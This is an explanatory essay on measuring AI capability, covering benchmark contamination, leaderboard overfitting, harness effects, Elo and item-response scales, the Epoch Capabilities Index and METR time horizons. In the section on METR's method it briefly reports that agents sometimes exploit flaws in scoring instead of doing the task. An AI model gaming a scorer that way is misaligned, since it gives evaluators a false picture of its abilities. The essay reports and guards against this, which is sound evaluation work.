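Testing on material newer than the model's training is more informative. On the original ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version using software flaws from the previous three months, on which the two models scored 39.0% and 5.5%. Astra stayed ahead, but no one could have predicted its score or the size of its lead from the original results. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

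### Public leaderboards and hidden tests

Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark without training on it, by submitting many versions and keeping the best result, which raises the score through luck alone. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a competition for coding agents with 58 tasks on its public leaderboard and one submission a day. Repeated scores for the same agent have a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. A team that submitted an unchanged agent on ten days and kept its best result could expect to gain about 2.3 tasks, or four points.

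In one prominent example, a competition's public ranking did not carry over to hidden tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses this competition, led by IBM researchers, in which AI agents handled industrial maintenance questions, such as which faults in a chiller its sensors could detect. All teams used the same language model. In the planning track they improved the instructions for drawing up a plan, and in the execution track they improved the software that carried it out. The organisers then ran each team's best public submission on the hidden tasks.

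For execution, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13, where 1 means the two orders match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. The team with the highest public score fell from 72.7% to a hidden score of 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

Although 149 teams had registered, only 13 were in that comparison. There were 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones, so each task was worth nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores among them. The score of a team with a true success rate of 55% would vary by about 15 points from luck alone, which is enough to change the ranking even if some teams really were better. The hidden tasks were also fairly similar to the public ones. The paper says they covered new classes of equipment, but the tasks it lists are mostly close variants about the same chillers.

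Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no signal about hidden performance, but 13 teams are too few to show that. A month later, the same lead author and colleagues called the result only suggestive in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), which gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to +0.45 for the correlation. In the planning track, with 20 teams, the correlation was 0.69, so the ranking partly carried over, but the average score still fell by 11.3 points.

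### The harness

A score gap between two models can also depend on the software around them. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two coding models with two harnesses. One was their own minimal nano-agent. The other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview had used during its training. The average scores over ten runs were:

| Harness | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-agent | 31.4% | 63.5% | 32.1 points |
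| R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.5 points |

The gap between the models went from very large to negligible, even though the models, tasks and tests were the same. Scores varied by only 1 to 1.5 points from run to run, which is too little to explain the change.

No harness is best for everything. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, combined four general-purpose harnesses with four models on up to six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. Settings can matter as much as the choice of harness. Huang found public results for o4-mini on the telecom part of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, that ranged from 42% to 99% across four ways of running the test.

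Comparisons in company announcements often mix such conditions. OpenAI notes that it tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in its own harness with two settings changed, and that the Claude scores on BenchCAD, another test in its table, come from a modified version. Results from a single evaluator can also shift. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Someone who compared a new model's score with an older model's score from before the upgrade would have credited the new model with part of that rise.

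### How often rankings carry over

Still, rankings often hold when the tasks change. Hardy and colleagues found them much more reliable than the scores themselves, and the planning track and the newer ExploitBench fit that pattern. Huang found that reweighting tasks left close pairs undecided more often than it reversed them. On the Open Agent leaderboard, which combines several benchmarks, all 66 comparisons among the top 12 systems held up when each benchmark counted equally. On DataAgentBench, a test of data analysis, the leader stayed the same even though scores moved by up to 9.2 points. But reweighting is a mild test because it reuses the same results.

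Predicting how models will compare on a different benchmark is harder. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues cite an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A ranking on one benchmark would be a good way to shortlist systems for another's tasks if the correlation were 0.85, but only a little better than choosing at random if it were 0.32.

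## Can different benchmarks be put on one scale?

Few AI systems have taken all the same tests, and scoring 60% on an easy benchmark can require less ability than scoring 20% on a hard one. Researchers have tried to solve this problem with capability scales, which give each system a single number inferred from many results, much like the familiar ratings for chess players. With a dependable scale, one might be able to convert the gap between two systems into a difference in success probability on any task of known difficulty.

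### Ratings from head-to-head results

In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the formula is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

If A's rating is 100 points higher, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so ratings of 300 and 200 give the same result as 3000 and 2900. In games that allow draws, the 64% is an expected score rather than a probability of winning.

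Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, explains that Elo ratings are a transformed version of the Bradley-Terry model. In that model each player has a strength s, which is a positive number, and:

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A's odds of winning are therefore s_A to s_B, and doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. Setting s = 10^(S/400) gives the Elo formula. A lead of 100 Elo points multiplies the odds by 1.78, and a lead of 120 points about doubles them.

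Arena, a public website formerly called LMArena, applies this kind of rating to AI models. Visitors see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. A 100-point lead means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. That figure isn't the higher-rated model's chance of completing a task, because both answers may be right or both wrong.

The difference would remain even if voters cared only about success. Suppose that they always choose the model that completed the task, and toss a coin when both did or neither did. If p_A and p_B are the two success probabilities, then:

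A's win rate = 0.5 + (p_A − p_B)/2

A win rate of 64% then implies a gap of 28 percentage points in success rate, but the two rates could be 28% and 0%, 60% and 32%, or 100% and 72%. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know the rates themselves. Real voters also care about tone and layout, among other things, so two models that complete every task could still be 100 rating points apart.

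The size of a rating gap also depends on how discerning the judges are. Lewis imagines two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will nearly always pick the better applicant, which would produce a large rating gap. An employer who notices only differences of 50% or more would produce a much smaller gap between the same two applicants.

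### Tasks in place of opponents

Item response theory, which was developed for educational testing, replaces the opponent with a test question. In its simplest form, the chance that a person of ability X correctly answers a question of difficulty Y is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(Y − X))

This is the ability-minus-difficulty model from the first section. As Lewis points out, it is also the Elo formula with a different unit, and one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. But a "win" here is a correct answer, so the formula gives a probability of success instead of a preference.

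A single scale also allows comparisons between systems that have no test in common. Two chess players who have never played each other can be compared through opponents they share. In the same way, if system A has taken only one test and system B only another, they can be compared using results from systems that took both, which show how much harder one test is than the other.

Some questions separate strong and weak candidates more sharply than others do. Most applications allow for this by multiplying the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope that is larger for these questions.

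### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to whole benchmarks. The paper is a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI uses the method for a regularly updated scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep.

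A fitting program estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from benchmark scores. The paper's data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible pairings. The program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between the scores they predicted and the actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. A benchmark ends up with a high difficulty if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

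The data alone can't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also uses a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives every other model a range of plausible values.

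Two models with index values of 145 and 150 illustrate how a gap on the index converts into scores. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For the stronger model, 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) gives log-odds of 0.97, or an expected score of 72%. For the weaker model, 0.21 × (145 − 145.4) gives −0.08, or 48%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08. The first three rows of this table are Epoch AI's, and the last two follow from the formula.

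| Index value | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

A gap on Epoch AI's index has no fixed value in percentage points. Rising from 145 to 150 on the index adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 10 on WeirdML. Rising from 155 to 160 adds only about a third of that 24-point gain on ARC-AGI. Converting an index gap into percentage points therefore requires the difficulty and slope of the tasks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index leaves out Elo-style benchmarks because its inputs must be scores between 0 and 1.

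Uncertainty about a model's index value makes its expected benchmark score uncertain too. In its data on the most capable models over time, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a value of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. On ARC-AGI's curve, that interval corresponds to expected scores of 50% to 66%.

### How well the index predicts scores

Ho and colleagues checked the fitted formula against the actual scores. R² averaged 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The mean squared error over all the data was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. The formula is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but its typical miss is larger than most of the gaps between leading models in the previous section.

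The paper also tests the scale against METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with published time horizons and keeping the rest for validation. The combined scale had an R² of 0.85. The GPQA Diamond science questions alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common with METR's data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted the time horizons worse than a constant guess would have, even though both measures are largely about software.

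This is good evidence that combining benchmarks captures something many single benchmarks miss. However, time horizons are also calculated from models' performance on a fixed set of test tasks, so the result shows that one kind of test predicts another, but not how either relates to paid work.

The prediction errors that Ho and colleagues highlight vary by developer and type of task. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the formula predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine images and text. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two dimensions explained most of the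 variation in scores. One was general capability, and the other was a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index show how much these differences can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index value of 146 and scored 10% on FrontierMath's first three tiers, while GPT-5 mini had a lower value, 144, and scored 20%. The spread was wider on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Nine entries had index values between 135 and 137, and their scores ranged from 22% to 58%:

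| Model | Index value | Mock AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 136.2 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% |
| o1-mini, medium setting | 135.4 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 136.4 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 135.4 | 58% |

The formula gives these models almost the same expected score. The index values are also calculated partly from these results, so predictions for a benchmark outside the index could be less accurate.

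The harness is another source of error. For many benchmarks, Ho and colleagues relied on outside results that used different harnesses for different models. When a model had several scores on a benchmark, they kept the highest. They also left out the many specialized agents built for SWE-bench Verified, because a system tuned to one benchmark could get an unrepresentative capability value. That makes sense for comparing models in general, but a business deploys a model in a particular harness, and the harness can widen or close the gap between two models.

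### Are the intervals real?

Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals the way a temperature scale does, where going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 21. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better, but not that the size of the gap shows how much better. Citing Lizka Vaintrob, Lewis compares measurements of AI to reflections in a funhouse mirror, which mostly keep things in order but distort the distances between them. For example, a benchmark with many tasks at one level of difficulty will magnify progress at that level.

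Lewis criticizes the Epoch Capabilities Index partly because the assumed curve determines the size of each interval. On a logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. On a straight line, the second rise would be 1.7 times the first.

It is hard to tell from AI benchmark scores which curve is right. Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. R² was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line, while another measure of fit, the AIC, slightly favoured the logistic curve. The chess rating system originally used a curve based on the normal distribution, but according to Lewis it later moved to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the original curve predicted. AI benchmarks provide much less evidence about such rare outcomes.

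Lewis considers the choice between these curves a fairly minor problem, because it affects individual gaps but not the broad picture. The correlation between the index and a plain ranking of the models is about 0.97. A more serious problem is that every benchmark's curve must have the same shape, though it can be shifted or stretched. A rise from 50% to 72% must represent the same gain as one from 88% to 95%, whether the benchmark tests chess puzzles or software. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

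Lewis also objects that people build and use benchmarks that can separate current models, so the measure changes along with the models. Epoch AI reports that the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. New benchmarks around that time concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Steeper slopes would be expected if the index had tilted toward reasoning, but also if progress had sped up and the newer benchmarks separated models more sharply. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

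### The Rasch case

The intervals have a definite meaning in one special case, the Rasch model, in which every question has the same slope. One extra unit of ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of answering any question correctly. Elo ratings work the same way, since a 100-point gain multiplies a player's odds against every opponent by the same factor.

The benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index have different slopes. Five index points add 1.05 to the log-odds of success on ARC-AGI but only 0.40 on WeirdML. Researchers could perhaps assemble a set of benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, and Lewis grants that capability would then be on a true interval scale.

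But the intervals would describe only success at answering test questions. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, their odds of answering correctly are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the first person's odds are 2.25 times the second's. That doesn't mean the first person is 2.25 times as good at mathematics. Lewis argues that researchers have to select tasks that fit the model to get a meaningful unit, and the unit then applies to success on tasks like those.

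This loss matters less for estimating success probabilities, because the conversion needs log-odds of success. But a gap in log-odds applies to real tasks only if those tasks have the same slope as the selected ones and depend on the same abilities.

### Epoch AI's position

Epoch AI's FAQ says that index values are meaningless on their own but that comparisons between models are meaningful. It describes the scale as linear, so that "in theory" a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis's essay disputes this claim about intervals. Other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, five more points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

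Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities and that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. They also ran 100 fits, each leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median estimated rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But the fits all used the same type of curve, and their agreement doesn't show that equal gaps in score represent equal differences in capability.

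People's impressions don't settle the question either. Lewis quotes a passage from the paper in which the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 comes out as possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. According to the passage, the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the change less noticeable, or the estimates for older models may be unreliable because there is less data on them. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions.

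Lewis has the better argument here. A claim that progress has doubled in speed requires ten points to mean the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, and Epoch AI offers no independent evidence that they do. Epoch AI finds the 2024 acceleration in several measures besides the index, but Lewis argues that those measures may be distorted in the same way. Epoch AI also warns that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

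### Probabilities without a true unit

Predicting success is less demanding than measuring the speed of progress, because it requires only a curve that matches observed results, not a true unit of capability. If Epoch AI cubed every index value and redrew each benchmark's curve to match, the gaps between models would change but every predicted score would stay the same. Stockfish's arbitrary internal units likewise convert into winning chances, as long as its developers keep refitting the curve.

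The choice of curve still matters beyond the range of those results. Suppose a company has tried two models, 10 index points apart, on its own tasks, and they completed 50% and 70% of them. The company could draw either a logistic curve or a straight line through those two results:

| Model to predict | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two | 60.4% | 60% |
| 10 points above the better one | 84% | 90% |
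| 20 points above the better one | 93% | 100% |

The logistic curve and the straight line nearly agree between the two tested models. Twenty points above the better model, the logistic curve implies that about one task in fourteen fails, while the straight line implies that none do. Buyers often want a prediction for the newest model, which usually scores above the range of their past results, so the choice of curve matters to them in practice even though the unit doesn't.

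Curves are also hard to fit when almost every model fails. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero. The same problem would arise for a type of work that models have only begun to manage.

The curve and the index values also have to come from the same fit. According to Epoch AI's FAQ, a model's value can shift when new results come in, even if its own scores haven't changed. For example, o3 has a value of about 144 in the data behind the mock AIME comparison, but 147 in the list of most capable models. Near the middle of a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, three index points correspond to about 15 percentage points. Combining a new index value with an old curve would be the same mistake as using an outdated Stockfish curve.

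Refitting can't remove the differences between models that have the same index value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking have nearly the same general value, so a conversion that uses only the general index would give them nearly the same chance of solving a mock AIME problem, although one solved 22% of the problems and the other 58%. Separate indexes for different kinds of work may reduce this error. Epoch AI publishes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a value of 155 overall and 160 in mathematics performs on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model with a general value of 160.

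## Can task length serve as the common unit?

To read a success probability off a capability scale, a company has to know how difficult the task is for AI systems, and it can't know that about its own work until some systems have tried it. But people can often estimate how long a job would take a person, and METR, whose time horizons Ho and colleagues used to check their scale, uses that time to measure difficulty. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Time horizons are the closest thing AI has to the chess conversion, because METR fits a logistic curve to real successes and failures, and anyone who knows a task's length can read a probability off the curve.

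### Timing people and running agents

METR bases its published horizons on a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a person about a second to projects of up to 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with measurements of new models, describes how METR measures task length. METR contracts professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian,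 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports about four human attempts at a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

For each new AI model, METR chooses a harness and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts every task in the suite, typically six to eight times, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure. People review suspicious successes because agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

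Task length measures how long a person takes, not how long the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time. METR also counts work as a long task only if it is a coherent whole. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, and many large office projects may divide into shorter tasks in the same way.

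### From two horizons to a curve

METR fits the following curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The log-odds of success are b × (ln h − ln t), so this is another version of ability minus difficulty, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

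METR finds the values of h and b that make the observed results most probable. The tasks come in about 80 families of similar problems, and METR divides the weight of each task by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much. To calculate an interval, METR repeats the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

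Two published numbers are enough to recover a model's curve. One is h itself. The other is the 80% horizon, t80, at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. That means (t80/h)^b = 1/4, which gives:

b = ln 4 / ln(h/t80)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, puts GPT-5's horizons at its release in August 2025 at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. The ratio is 5.48, so b is 1.386/1.701, or about 0.8. The older model o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, which give a b of about 0.9. The two curves give almost the same chance of success on six-minute tasks, 93% for GPT-5 and 92% for o3, but 53% and 44% on two-hour tasks.

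The gain from a longer horizon depends on the task in the same way. With b = 0.8, doubling h from two hours to four has these effects:

| Task length | h = 2 hours | h = 4 hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91.7% | 95.0% | 3 points |
| 30 minutes | 75.2% | 84.1% | 9 points |
| 2 hours | 50.0% | 63.5% | 14 points |
| 4 hours | 36.5% | 50.0% | 14 points |
| 16 hours | 15.9% | 24.8% | 9 points |

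The doubling adds 0.55 to the log-odds on every row. But a support team with six-minute jobs would hardly notice it, while a team with half-day jobs would see about one more of every seven jobs completed.

Like benchmark scores, these chances are averages, taken over many tasks of the same length. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon at release. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

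### How much depends on the analysis

In March 2026 METR published a study of how its modelling choices affect the horizons, partly because it had just corrected a mistake. Its fitting program had used regularisation, a common way to avoid fitting noise, in the form of a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve for a strong model crosses 50% at a longer task, so the error inflated the best models' horizons. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

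A steeper curve can lower a model's time horizon even when its results improve. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, METR changed the data so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the fit heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for each result is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure on a task with a 90% predicted chance of success adds a penalty of 2.3, while a failure on one with a 99.9% chance adds 6.9. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, because a flatter curve makes less confident predictions. The data has no tasks over 30 hours to keep the curve low at that end, so the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

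The change also affects the forecasts. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes with the real data, and METR reports a little over two hours with the altered data. In the formula above, b rises from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The predicted chance of success rises from 81% to about 89% on a one-hour task but falls from 37% to about 24% on a 30-hour task, even though the model's results on long tasks are the same.

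METR also tried eleven other ways to fit the curve. One multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has some chance of failure. Another gives all models the same slope, and several smooth the observed success rates without assuming any formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

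METR tested which methods predict best by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting the curve for each model, and predicting that model's results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope had the lowest error on both measures, which suggests that most of the difference between GPT-5's slope and o3's is noise. Most of the other logistic versions had similar errors, and so did two curves of quite different shapes, so the data are not enough to determine which shape is right.

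The following table gives the study's main results for recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Mostly down |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller effect |
| Correction for errors in task length | Down about 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible | Up about 20%, but anywhere from 0% to 50% is possible |

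The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 came from leaving out 34 public tasks, and four of them account for most of it. These four are open-ended machine learning problems on which Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

### Errors in the human times

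The last row of the table covers errors in measuring how long tasks take humans. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, so these errors tend to make the best models' 50% horizons too long.

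METR can't remove the errors in its task lengths, so it estimated their effect by adding more random error to hundreds of copies of the data, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. With this correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With private tasks alone, it fell to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR warns against taking these numbers too literally, because adding as much error as the data probably already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

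Even so, the probabilities for shorter tasks hardly move. The original analysis and the lowest of these versions give Opus 4.6 the following chances:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance on a 1-hour task | Chance on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 81% | 56% |
| Private tasks, corrected for errors in length | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 80% | 42% |

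The 50% horizon falls by more than half, but the forecast for a one-hour task changes by only one percentage point, because the suite has many tasks of about that length and few very long ones. For a company with mostly short jobs, the 50% horizon is a poor guide to how uncertain the forecast is.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the human times could instead be too short, because METR's averages ignore people who tried a task and failed. Those failures are evidence that the task takes longer than the average successful attempt, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

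An error that stretched every task length by the same factor would stretch h too, so t/h and the predictions for METR's own tasks would stay the same. The error would matter to a company that times its own jobs differently. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With b = 0.8, that would turn a 50% chance into 66% or 34%.

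### Running out of long tasks

METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. Long tasks are especially scarce. When METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31. The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new suite was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

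The interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, was much wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the slope stays the same, that interval implies a 44% to 78% chance of success on an eight-hour task. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, but still concluded within two months that a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 had been much too conservative.

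By May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. As with a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, such results can rule out short horizons but not very long ones.

In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that requires judgement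 than on coding.

In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June on an open-ended research task, when it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Such tasks might take a person no longer than a programming job that the same models complete reliably, and a curve based only on length would predict the same chance of success for both.

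### Does length measure difficulty?

The formula works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models, and by a regular amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They related difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which could rise faster in some places than in others, instead of a straight line. In one of their two versions, each task's difficulty can also differ from the average for its length.

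They found that task length predicts difficulty for AI models well over the suite as a whole, but that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

Both of their versions predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's logistic curve with a common slope, on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement comes from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the curves nearly coincide. So the flat region matters a good deal for the history of AI progress but less for choosing between current systems. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours to follow a straight line either, and forecasts of a current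 model's success on such tasks would depend on that part of the curve.

Lewis also argues, more generally, that a time horizon is roughly an exponential of the raw score on METR's tasks, so steady gains in score look like explosive growth. The formula shows why this could happen. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of length, from one second to 30 hours. That range contains about 16.7 doublings, so for a model in the middle of it, each doubling of the horizon h adds about 6 percentage points to the average success rate. A gain of 18 points would then multiply the horizon by about eight.

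Nguyen and Fithian's results support Lewis here. Their analysis gives each model an ability score in log-odds, without converting it into human time. When they put these scores on an exponential scale, with two constants chosen to match METR's published horizons, the results were almost identical to those horizons (R² = 0.996). The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons more closely than the time horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own analysis did. METR's horizon may therefore be mainly an ability score on an exponential scale, labelled in hours.

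This weakens claims about how fast AI is improving, because the exponential shape depends partly on the choice of unit. It matters less for predicting success, for the same reason as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hours are also more practical than index points, because a manager can estimate how long a job would take an employee but has no way to guess that its difficulty is 145.4.

### Work outside the suite

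That advantage depends on human time predicting AI success as well on the manager's tasks as it does on METR's. Nguyen and Fithian cite two results suggesting that it often doesn't. When METR applied its method to questions about videos in 2025, it found little correlation between how long people took and how often AI models succeeded. In 2026, Mertens and colleagues found that human time was also a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

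Horizons also differ between fields. METR replies that it found similar exponential growth in other domains but different absolute horizons, and that it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This supports the growth trend but doesn't justify applying a model's software horizon to other fields. If a model's horizon in another field is ten times shorter than in software and b is still 0.8, a task with an 80% chance of success on the software curve actually has a 39% chance. If the horizon is a hundred times shorter, the chance is 9%.

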